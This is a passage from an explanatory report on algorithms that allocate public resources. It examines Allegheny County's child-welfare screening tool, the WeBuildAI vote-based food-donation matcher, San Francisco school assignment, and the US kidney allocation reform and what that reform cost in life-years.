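| Accurate decisions to investigate | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| White children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Accurate decisions not to investigate | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Share of reported children investigated | 48.2% | 46.2% |

After adjusting for differences between the children, the evaluators estimated that staff correctly chose to investigate about 24 more children a month, almost all of them white. They may also have wrongly left out about 11 more a month, though that estimate was not statistically significant. Decisions did not become more consistent between screeners. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool had "a modest positive effect on some screening outcomes".

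One strength of the design is that the investigators who decided on further action had not seen the scores, so they could not simply have followed them. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the county changed other rules at the same time, such as the age below which children must get a home visit. The measure of accuracy also counts new reports, which the designers abandoned as a target partly because Black children were over-represented in them. Allegheny County DHS warned in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that if people report Black families too readily, a correct decision to leave a family alone can look like a mistake.

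Staff investigated only 61 percent of the reports that the tool marked for automatic investigation, so the evaluation measured the effect of a tool that staff often overruled.

A second phase of the Stanford evaluation followed children reported between October 2019 and March 2021. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), staff were now less likely to investigate low-risk reports and much more likely to investigate high-risk ones. Removals after an investigation fell significantly. Among the abuse reports that staff must investigate anyway, removals fell by a smaller amount that was not significant. This suggests that the tool may have helped, but a significant result in only one group does not prove that the two groups differed. More than half of the later period also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic.

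### Racial gaps, with and without workers' judgment

The county's 2024 review states that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". It cites the second Stanford evaluation, which found that the gap between Black and white children narrowed by 32 percent for investigations, 92 percent for opened cases and 100 percent for removals. The county's fuller summary marks only the 92 percent result as statistically significant, but the 2024 review omits this.

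Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) used a stronger design in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They measured how the racial gap changed after the county introduced the tool, and estimated what would have happened without it from the change among reports the tool did not affect. DHS writes that the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The county calls this study independent, but two of its three authors disclose that they helped build the tool.

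Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. *Better Together?* reports that access to an algorithm lowered the investigation rate for Black children by 13 percentage points, but describes its estimates as imprecise.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) seem at first to have found the opposite. Pandey and Saxena report their result as a 20 percent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children under the algorithm alone, which workers reduced to 9 percent. These are apparently percentage points, so a 20 percent disparity would mean, for example, investigating 60 percent of Black children and 40 percent of white children. The 20 percent figure is an estimate, because the county has never let the algorithm decide alone. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with updated data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial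 Disparities"*, and the main findings held.

The findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone. Screeners and the tool together may well produce a smaller gap than either would alone. Pandey and Saxena credit the reduction to workers' discretion, which explains why the gap was smaller than the tool alone would have produced, but not why it shrank after screeners began using the tool.

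Screeners' judgment also helped when a glitch caused the tool to show some wrong scores in its first year. Their decisions followed the scores it should have shown more closely than the ones it did show, according to DHS's account of research by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), also found that investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the tool's launch.

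Parents could disagree about whether that is progress. The gap in opened cases narrowed largely because the county opened more cases on white children. Parents who believe the agency had been overlooking white children in danger would welcome this, but those who believe it intervenes too much in poor families' lives would see it reaching more of those families. As Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out, nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment in each group, so a smaller gap in investigations could mean either fairer treatment or more missed harm.

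## Combining stakeholders' judgments into one algorithm: matching food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, let outsiders influence an algorithm far more directly than Allegheny County did. The charity sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a small model of their own judgment. The algorithm then counted the models' votes on where each donation should go. In a simulation, it spread food more evenly than the charity's dispatchers had, without longer drives. But the researchers did not compare it with an algorithm designed by experts alone, so the study can't show what participation added. The tool the charity uses today does not seem to use votes.

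### What the charity had to decide

When a shop has food about to expire, it calls the charity. A dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, and a volunteer accepts the job in an app and drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember the places they had recently sent food. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more fairly.

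Those aims can conflict with keeping drives short. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but favours organisations in wealthier areas, where donors often are. Sending it where need is greatest may mean longer drives and more work for staff to find volunteers. Staff were unsure how to balance the two, so the researchers spent a year working on the question with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors.

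### Building a model of one person's judgment

In an earlier study, the researchers had asked people involved with the charity what made an allocation fair. From the answers, they chose the eight factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data: travel time, the recipient's size, the type of food, how long ago the recipient last got a donation, how many it had received in three months, and the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might hint at clients' race, gender or age.

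Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions, choosing which of two randomly generated organisations should get a donation. A program looked for the weights that best reproduced those answers, using a linear formula:

utility of organisation x for person i = βᵢ · x = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + … + βᵢₖxₖ

Here x lists an organisation's factor values, and βᵢ lists the weights person i gives them. Utility means the benefit the person thinks a donation would bring to society, not to themselves. The model adds random variation around this value, because people are inconsistent when two options are close. The researchers also tried more flexible formulas, but these generally predicted answers less well, probably because each person had answered too few questions to fit them.

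In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor. Some found this clarified their thinking. One volunteer had favoured large organisations in some answers and small ones in others, and decided while writing her rule that size should not matter. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models.

Fifteen participants reached the third session, where they compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the rule they had written. One of the five, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his rule even though it matched 76 percent of his answers on 50 new questions and the learned model matched 90 percent. He thought that policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case reactions, and he didn't trust the answers that the learned model was meant to reproduce.

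The way the researchers asked could also change what people said. One staff member thought of real places and gave priority to travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, but she favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. Someone who had used only one method might never have noticed this conflict. She eventually chose the learned model because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

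The other eight participants dropped out before they could make this choice, mostly because their schedules or jobs had changed. The final algorithm still counted votes from their learned models, although the participants had never checked those models.

### How the models vote

The next table uses invented numbers and only two factors, travel time and poverty, each scaled from 0 to 1. In each model, the first weight is for travel time and the second is for poverty.

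| | Pantry | Shelter | After-school club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Poverty rate | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Utility with weights −8 and 5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Utility with weights −4 and 6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Utility with weights −10 and 11 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

For the pantry, the first model calculates −8 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = −0.1. It ranks the pantry first, the shelter second and the club third. The second model ranks them in the reverse order, and the third ranks the shelter first.

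Lee and colleagues used the Borda rule to combine such rankings. With m options, each model gives m − k points to the option it ranks in position k, so three options get 2, 1 and 0 points. Suppose two participants have the first set of weights, two have the second and one has the third.

| Ranking | Models | Points for pantry | Points for shelter | Points for club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry, shelter, club | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
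| Club, shelter, pantry | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Shelter, pantry, club | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The shelter wins because no model ranks it last, even though only one ranks it first. If only first choices counted, the pantry and the club would tie and the shelter would come last.

In the real system, the votes were unequal. Nearly all the participants who discussed the question thought a group's voting power should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. They reasoned that staff ran the operation and knew it best. The members of each group then shared its votes equally, so each employee had about 15 votes out of 100, each recipient organisation had three and each donor had fewer than two.

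Dispatchers kept the final decision on each donation. The software showed them the 12 organisations with the most points and how each group had ranked them. Most participants liked this arrangement. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know which recipient loved peaches and baked peach pies.

### Why Borda tolerates errors in the models

A model that predicts 80 or 90 percent of someone's choices will still misplace many organisations when it ranks hundreds of them. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, asked which voting rules would give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. They proved that the Borda rule is robust to prediction errors, but that a large family of rules based on majority preferences between pairs of options is not. Ariel Procaccia, who worked on both projects, explains informally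 in his lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) that under the Borda rule, errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far enough apart.

The result depends on how the errors arise. The lecture uses a standard model in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order:

probability of a predicted ranking ∝ φᵈ

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for better predictions. Under this model, errors often swap two neighbours in a ranking but rarely swap options that are far apart.

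Suppose 100 people rank 20 organisations. Sixty people put A just above B, and the other 40 put B ten places above A. A majority prefers A, but B has more Borda points, because it gains 400 points over A from the 40 people and loses only 60 from the others. If φ is 0.5, each model has a one in three chance of swapping neighbours and a less than 1 percent chance of swapping options ten places apart. About 20 of the 60 models that should rank A above B will therefore rank B above A, and the predicted majority will favour B by about 60 to 40. A majority rule would give the wrong answer, and adding more people in the same proportions would make this error more certain. B wins under the Borda rule on both the true and the predicted rankings.

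This guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that many models share. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations, but in a linear model utility can only rise or only fall as size increases. If many models get this wrong in the same direction, adding up their points won't cancel the error. The proof also doesn't establish whether Borda is the fairest rule. In the example, B wins against the wishes of 60 of the 100 people, some of whom might object.

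### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity handled over five months in 2018, with 380 possible recipients. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Algorithm | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 42 | 68 |
| Median donations per organisation | 4 | 2 |
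| Most donations to one organisation | 20 | 59 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 20% | about 5% |
| Median distance | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 21.6% | 18.3% |

They also tried choosing at random among organisations that were open and accepted the type of food. This had a Gini index of 32 but ignored need. The algorithm distributed food less evenly because it sent more to poorer areas, as participants had wanted.

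The algorithm improved equity without lengthening drives, but it was compared with overworked dispatchers choosing from memory. They were probably well short of the best achievable balance between equity and distance, much like the American tax assessors whose valuations became both fairer and more accurate with better data. The algorithm also had an easier task than the dispatchers. The simulation accounted for opening hours and types of food, but Lee and colleagues say that they applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face. In practice, a pantry may also be full or have nobody available to answer the phone.

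Experts working alone might have designed an equally good algorithm. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) designed a matching algorithm using data from the same charity, and report that it too was much fairer than existing practice. No published test compares the two algorithms. Any sensible algorithm that considers how long an organisation has waited would probably spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers did.

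An expert's rule can be simple. In *Automating Food Drop*, Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024) designed the algorithm for an Indiana programme that finds food banks for truckloads of food that buyers have rejected. It compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has received less food per person served. In simulations for Indiana, food per person soon became almost equal, and drivers travelled on average 12 percent further than on their shortest route through a food bank. The programme's platform went live in April 2024. Psomas had also worked on WeBuildAI. The Indiana problem is different, so the figures aren't comparable, but the researchers found a good balance between equal shares and driving distance without any votes, though they had to decide for themselves what counted as fair and how much extra driving was acceptable.

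WeBuildAI therefore shows an improvement on the dispatchers, but it can't show whether participation made the algorithm better or worse. Testing that would require comparing it with an expert-designed algorithm that used the same data and factors, on an agreed measure of success. The participatory version would have an obvious advantage if success meant matching stakeholders' own priorities, whereas an expert asked to reduce miles driven would need only to minimise distance.

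The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew little about how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of recipient organisations represented them. All but one of the participants were white, which the team says reflects Pittsburgh's volunteers and charity workers. The researchers planned to recruit clients and more people from minorities in the next version.

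### What the charity uses now

The researchers also planned to deploy the voting system, but there is no published evidence that the charity ever used it for live donations. In his 2026 lecture, Procaccia still presented the 2018 donations as the evidence of its performance. Field tests at the charity are possible, since *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports one of a different algorithm.

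Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue and other charities use a related tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which shows them a ranked list when they enter a donation. Food Rescue Hero, which runs the software platform, describes it in *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* and lists the tool among its 2024 updates. The tool grew out of work with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study, and another researcher. It removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or haven't had a donation for a while. The description doesn't mention stakeholder models or voting.

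The tool also leaves out food insecurity in the areas that recipients serve, because the available data have geographical gaps. In the WeBuildAI study, staff gave most weight to travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups weighted poverty, income and food access about as heavily as those two factors. The live tool therefore resembles the staff's models more than the other groups'. This may be due to the missing data rather than anyone's preference, but either way the tool doesn't account for food insecurity in the area when it considers an organisation in a poor neighbourhood.

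The lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue says the tool has helped staff send food to newer and underserved organisations and cut the time they spend searching. Food Rescue Hero gives no figures for either.

### When a majority's preferences override a minority's

Models of individual voters predate the food project. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built them from responses to the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. They combined the models by averaging the voters' weights into a single set.

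Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that averaging gives minorities less than their share. They imagined two groups, each of which agrees internally, and drew each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average is an arrow somewhere between the two, and its direction determines who wins each dispute:

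minority's share of disputes won = angle between the majority's arrow and the average ÷ angle between the two groups' arrows

By this calculation, a minority of 30 percent wins about 28 percent of disputes when the arrows are 60 degrees apart, 26 percent at 90 degrees and 13 percent at 150 degrees. The minority's share falls as the disagreement grows because opposing weights cancel out, leaving the larger group's weights to dominate.

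People can also misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always exaggerate its weights enough to completely offset the minority's. Whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of strategies, the majority wins every dispute.

WeBuildAI's algorithm did not average weights, so these results don't apply to it directly. But Borda can be harsher on a minority than averaging is. With only two options, Borda is an ordinary majority vote, and a united group with 70 percent of the votes always wins. With many options, a minority can sometimes win, as the 40 people who ranked B far above A did in the earlier example. How well Borda protects a minority therefore depends on which other options are on the list.

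Lee and colleagues thought it virtually impossible for participants to gain by answering dishonestly, because each participant's model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. This is persuasive for any single donation, but the manager of a small pantry in a poor area doesn't need to predict donations. If she favoured small organisations in poor areas in every answer, her model would help her pantry for as long as the system ran, though her three votes in 100 would limit the effect. Feffer and colleagues also note that using Borda instead of averaging doesn't necessarily solve the problem of strategic voting.

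The charity's three staff members held 46 percent of the votes, so they were the best placed to override others. One volunteer was troubled to see that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she trusted the charity less.

One alternative is to pick a participant at random and follow that person's preferences. A 30 percent minority would then win 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying about their preferences. Feffer and colleagues mention the usual objection that this leaves very important decisions too much to chance. That objection is weaker for a food charity, because if the software drew a new participant's model for each donation, chance would largely even out over 1,760 donations. Dispatchers might still find it hard to explain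 any single choice.

### Rejecting all the options: school assignment

Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that a fairer voting rule would not help people who dislike every option. Their example is San Francisco's public schools. From 2011, families could rank as many schools as they liked, including all 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm gave children places as high on their lists as possible. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. In 2018 its board voted to redesign the system because families were unhappy and schools remained segregated.

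The algorithm was satisfying the rankings, as its designers intended, but the rankings themselves were segregated. Robertson and Salehi point out that the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. White, well-off parents told them that their peers strongly preferred a few schools, often those with more children like theirs. A poorer parent with no car, in a city with few school bus routes, may rank a nearby school first without thinking it the best.

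Families also could not use a ranked list to ask for something else. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good education. A parent who agreed could only rank existing schools.

Robertson, Albiston and colleagues (2023), in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, added interviews from neighbouring Oakland, bringing the total across the two cities to 27. They found that officials can misread rankings. If few poor families apply to a well-funded school, the district may assume they haven't heard of it and send out leaflets, when those families need a bus. Granting a high share of first choices can look like success while hiding the same problem. Researching schools also takes time, and some parents have much less of it than others. The interviewees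 were not a representative sample, and the San Francisco group included few marginalised families.

Food Rescue's participants had more freedom than these parents, because they set weights on factors and were thinking about the public good rather than a place for their own child. Robertson and Salehi recommend that kind of input for schools. They accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources, and cite WeBuildAI in support. WeBuildAI may not meet that condition, since the staff had so many votes and the charity's clients had none. Participants could weigh poverty against distance, but they could not use their models to request a refrigerated van or deliveries on a different day.

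### Letting participants set the objective

Another response is to ask people what the algorithm should aim for as well as what they want from it. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, worked out how this would change the division of goods. A designer normally maximises the sum of everyone's benefits. In their version, people can also say how much they dislike inequality, and the algorithm maximises the sum of these adjusted values:

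value to person i = own benefit − αᵢ × (average amount by which others are ahead) − βᵢ × (average amount by which others are behind)

Suppose two pantries can share a truckload of food. The whole load would bring 10 units of benefit to pantry A or 9 to pantry B. The standard method gives it all to A, for a total benefit of 10. If α and β are 0.2 for both pantries, the new method divides the load so that each gets 4.74 units of benefit.

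| | All to A | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to A | 10 | 4.74 |
| Benefit to B | 0 | 4.74 |
| Total benefit | 10 | 9.47 |
| Total value after adjusting for inequality | 6 | 9.47 |

Total benefit falls by about 5 percent and the total by the pantries' own standard rises by more than half, but A loses more than half of its benefit. Shirali and colleagues proved that the proportional loss in total benefit grows at most in line with people's dislike of inequality, and does not grow with the number of people. The gain can be many times larger than that loss. In the worst case, though, one person's benefit can shrink by a factor close to the number of participants. Shirali and colleagues note that this tends to happen when people want the same things and the standard method would have given one person nearly everything.

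This partly answers the criticism of school assignment. A family could say that it cared about equality between children as well as its own child's place, which it can't do with a ranked list. The method gives minorities less protection, because it still adds up everyone's values, so a large group's wishes can outweigh a small group's. People might exaggerate their dislike of inequality when it suits them, although Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to encourage honest answers. The results are purely mathematical, and no one has shown that parents or pantry managers could put a number on α.

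The designer also draws up the list of possible objectives, and the goods to be divided stay the same. A family could give more weight to equality, but it could not ask the district to improve a nearby school. To influence choices like that, people need decision-making power earlier, when an organisation is deciding what problem to solve and whether an algorithm is the right way to solve it. 412 Food Rescue had already decided it wanted a matching algorithm when it invited people to help design one.

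## Ten years of public negotiation over who gets a kidney

The people who designed 412 Food Rescue's algorithm weighed fairness against driving distance. American kidney patients and doctors faced a harder version of that choice, and spent ten years debating whether donated kidneys should go to the people who would gain the most years of life or everyone who needs one should have a similar chance. In simulations, a rule that put efficiency first added 25,794 years of life for each year's transplants, and the compromise that took effect in 2014 added 8,380. The difference of 17,414 years may be the clearest measure anyone has made of how much efficiency a negotiated algorithm gives up. But legal advice accounts for a large part of the difference, and the figures overstate how many years patients gain from their transplants.

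### A formula that contains predictions

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the US rules for sharing organs from dead donors. When a kidney becomes available, software lists the compatible patients in order, and staff offer the kidney to each patient's doctor in turn. The rules are public, and OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* describes the ones that took effect in 2014. The software sorts patients into categories, such as children or patients near the donor, then ranks them by points within each category. Patients get one point for each year of waiting, four if they once donated an organ, and up to 202 if their immune systems would reject most kidneys.

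This is not a learning system. Committee members chose the categories and points, and the software doesn't adjust them in response to results. But the formula uses two statistical predictions, which researchers estimated from past transplants. One index uses ten facts about a donor to compare how long the kidney is likely to last with how long others would. The other, the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, predicts how long a patient will live after a transplant. For a patient without diabetes, it is:

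score = 0.047 × (years of age over 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if the patient has had a transplant before + 0.130 if the patient has not started dialysis

Lower scores mean longer expected survival. Diabetes adds 1.262 and makes the other factors count for less. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a 2025 critique, compares a 27-year-old with diabetes, two failed transplants and eight years on dialysis with a 64-year-old who has not started dialysis. Both score about 1.96, so the formula predicts about the same survival for both.

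Given two patients, the score correctly identifies the one who will live longer about 69 percent of the time. That is less accurate than the child welfare model in Allegheny County, which reached 76 percent on a similar measure. According to OPTN, a model with every available factor would reach only about 71 percent, so the simple formula loses very little accuracy. The committee also limited the harm from errors by using the score only to divide patients into two groups, not to rank individuals.

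### Ranking patients by the years they would gain

Under the old rules, priority depended mainly on how long a patient had been on the list. A 25-year-old could get a kidney that would soon wear out, and then need another, while a kidney that might have lasted decades went to someone with a few years to live. In 2003 the OPTN's board ordered a review, and a year later it told the reviewers to consider how much life each transplant would add.

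The result was a measure called life years from transplant, or LYFT, which *Calculating Life Years from Transplant (LYFT)* (2008) defines for each pairing of a patient with a kidney:

LYFT = expected median lifespan with this kidney − expected median lifespan on dialysis

The median is the time by which half of similar patients would have died. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 30 more years with the kidney and 14 on dialysis, a healthy 62-year-old would live 12 and 6, and a 62-year-old with heart disease would live 7 and 4. Their scores are the differences, 16, 6 and 3. Younger patients usually have more years to gain, and healthier ones are more likely to live long enough to gain them.

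The reviewers also tried softer versions. One that Wolfe, Leichtman and colleagues (2010) list in *Final Analyses for Data Requests from the OPTN Kidney Transplantation Committee Meeting* used this score:

priority = LYFT × (1 − D) + years on dialysis × D + up to 4 points for being hard to match

Here D runs from 0 for the best kidneys to 1 for the worst. The best kidneys would go mostly to the people with the most to gain, and the worst mostly to those who had been on dialysis longest.

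### From LYFT to the 20 percent rule

*Voices in the Code*, a book by the scholar David Robinson, is the main history of what followed. He summarised it at a panel discussion that Hendrix (2023) transcribed under the same title. In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors met in Dallas to discuss LYFT. The organisers showed them a chart in which people in their twenties would get 23 percent of kidneys instead of 7 percent, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by roughly half.

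Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, was one of the speakers. He had run marathons and looked after his health for decades, which had helped his kidneys last. He said he would have had a much better chance of getting a kidney under LYFT if his own had failed when he was young. Robinson also expected LYFT to favour wealthier and whiter patients, who tended to have had better medical care and fewer other illnesses.

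In *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), the OPTN asked for written comments between September and December 2008. It held another forum in St Louis the following January. Afterwards the committee dropped LYFT. Robinson attributes the decision partly to objections like Grawe's. The OPTN gives more practical reasons: the formula had too many variables, and a patient's place could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date.

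The second proposal, in February 2011, had two parts. The best 20 percent of kidneys would go first to the 20 percent of patients with the longest expected survival. The rest would go first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Robinson describes age matching as a way to keep everyone's chance of a kidney roughly the same, but the simulations don't fully support this. Wolfe and colleagues found that people aged 50 and over would get about 46 percent of kidneys under the combined rule, down from 57 percent under the 2009 rules.

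In August 2011 the committee heard that age matching might break the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a report of an earlier talk by Robinson, attributes this legal objection to the government. The committee consulted lawyers and gave up age matching.

The third proposal kept the first part of the second, giving the 20 percent of patients with the longest expected survival priority over other adults for the best 20 percent of kidneys. The other 80 percent would go to patients according to points, mostly for time spent waiting. The survival score still counts every year of age over 25, but as one of four medical factors. The OPTN took comments on this version until December 2012 and introduced it in late 2014.

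### What the compromise cost in life-years

Researchers tested more than 50 versions of the rules in a simulation and published the results. UNOS, the non-profit that ran the system for the government, compared the main ones (UNOS, 2012). The gains are for one year of transplants. The baseline for the adopted rule is the rules then in force, while the baseline for the two rules with age matching is slightly different because it includes a few changes to those in force, such as counting the time patients spent on dialysis before joining the waiting list.

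| Rule | Life-years gained | Kidneys going to people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT, with kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Top 20% matched by survival, the rest by age | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching alone | 14,044 | 45% |
| Top 20% matched by survival (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

The adopted rule kept about a third of the gain from LYFT. The 17,414 life-years given up come to about a year and a half per transplant, with around 11,400 recipients a year. In return, older patients kept far more of their access.

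These totals count how long recipients live after a transplant, and a rule can raise them by choosing younger people, who would also have lived longer on dialysis. OPTN reports a better measure, the extra years a recipient gains compared with staying on the waiting list. Under the adopted rule, this rises from 5.01 to 5.27 years per transplant. After accounting for a slight fall in the number of recipients, the total gain is about 2,100 years, a quarter of the official 8,380. The gain from age matching falls from 14,044 to about 4,800 years. LYFT ranked patients by extra years, so it would probably have kept more of its advantage, but the compromise is still likely to have given up well under 17,414 years.

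The simulation also rests on assumptions that could push the answer either way:

- Doctors put the same patients on the list and accept the same kinds of kidneys whatever the rule. The committee doubted this. If older patients lost access, it expected hospitals to start accepting lower-quality kidneys for them. Wolfe and colleagues tried to model such a change but left the results out because of unsolved problems.
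- Lifespans are projections from statistical models, in this case models based on patients from 1987 to 2007. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* argues that such estimates need updating, partly because people aged 55 and over grew from 33 percent of candidates in 1999 to 55 percent in 2021.
- Each run covers one year of patients and kidneys. The early LYFT runs used patients from 2003 and later runs used patients from 2008 or after, so comparisons between them are approximate.
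- The survival estimates in the national-sharing run ignore the effects of shipping so many kidneys long distances. Wolfe and colleagues warned readers not to treat them as realistic.

The simulated gain from the adopted rule was stable. In June 2013, UNOS (2013) gave the board revised simulations with shorter lifespans under both the old and new rules, but multiplying lifespans by recipients again gives a gain of about 8,400 life-years.

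### Who changed the rule

The table lets us roughly separate the loss at each step. Moving from LYFT to the 2011 proposal gave up 10,571 life-years, and dropping age matching on legal advice gave up another 6,843. Legal concerns therefore account for about two fifths of the total loss. No court had ruled on age matching, so the committee was reacting to a legal risk.

It is harder to say whose objections led to the first step. Patients said LYFT was unfair and hospitals said it was unworkable, often at the same forums, and either objection alone might have been enough. Professionals did have easier access to the process. At the St Louis forum, for example, the American Society of Transplant Surgeons asked for a simulation of its proposal to give kidneys from donors under 35 to patients under 35, and the researchers added it to their list.

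Patients never had the power to decide. They could speak at forums, send comments and work through groups such as the American Association of Kidney Patients, but the committee wrote the proposals and the OPTN's board voted on them. Most of the committee members whom the OPTN thanks by name are doctors. In Arnstein's terms this was consultation, though the patients were unusually well informed. They saw forecasts of what each rule would do to people like them, and the OPTN explained in writing why it had dropped each earlier plan. In Hendrix's transcript, Robinson argues that making the data public would not have been enough without the people who drew the graphs and wrote plain summaries. He also found that the debate changed people's minds about what was fair.

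The reformers decided not to address one of the largest sources of unfairness. Under the local-priority system, a patient's chances depended heavily on which of several dozen areas they lived in. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued over the boundaries, which could send a lung from across the river in New Jersey to someone less ill. Robinson says a court then settled in days questions that the long public process had not. OPTN (2019) later proposed replacing the kidney boundaries with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital.

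### What happened after 2014

The clearest change was for patients who are hardest to match. Before the reform, patients whose immune systems would reject nearly every kidney got about 0.09 compatible offers a year, versus about 17 for patients without this problem. Gentry reports in *Transplant trends* that the figure for patients incompatible with at least 99 percent of donors, apparently their share of all transplants, rose from 1.6 to 14.0 percent after the reform.

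Racial gaps also narrowed. Under the old rules, waiting time began when a doctor put a patient on the list, which favoured people who saw specialists early. The new rules also count time on dialysis before listing. In Hendrix's transcript, Robinson describes a chart in which transplant rates for listed patients of different races converge after 2014. Other things changed in those years too, but earlier simulations had shown a similar effect. When Wolfe and colleagues added dialysis time and a few smaller changes to the old rules in their simulations, the share of kidneys going to Black patients rose from 33.9 to 36.7 percent. Total lifespan after transplant fell by about half a percent, which was within the normal variation between runs, so these changes seem to have sacrificed almost no years of life, unlike protecting older patients' access.

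Other gaps remained. The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) reports that hard-to-match Black patients still had less access than similar white patients. Few people with diabetes qualified for the top 20 percent, and diabetes is more common among Black and Hispanic patients. Location still mattered more than the factors people had argued about. Gentry estimated that transplant rates for two patients with the same priority in different areas would typically differ by a factor of 1.81, while being in the top 20 percent raised the rate only by a factor of 1.4.

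Nobody can yet check the forecast of 8,380 life-years directly. In the simulation, recipients lived a median of about 12.7 years after transplant, so if it was right, more than half of the people who received kidneys in the first year of the new rules are still alive.

### The 2022 weighting exercise

The OPTN next planned to abolish the categories. A system called continuous distribution would give each patient one total score, with a weight for each aim, instead of placing everyone inside a circle ahead of everyone outside it. In early 2022, the OPTN invited anyone interested to help set the weights.

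*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports how 431 participants ranked eight aims, each represented by a type of patient. They compared the aims in pairs and said which should count for more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Software turned the answers into weights. Patients who urgently needed a kidney because they could no longer have dialysis came first, and those a short drive from the donor hospital came last. Participants also put children and hard-to-match patients ahead of adults whose expected lifespan suited the kidney, which suggests that maximising life-years was no more popular in 2022 than in 2007.

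The descriptions may have shaped the ranking. "Urgent" meant a patient who would die without a transplant, and few people would put anyone else first. One participant pointed out that such cases are rare, so a large weight on urgency would affect few allocations. Another warned that doctors could exaggerate urgency to help their own patients.

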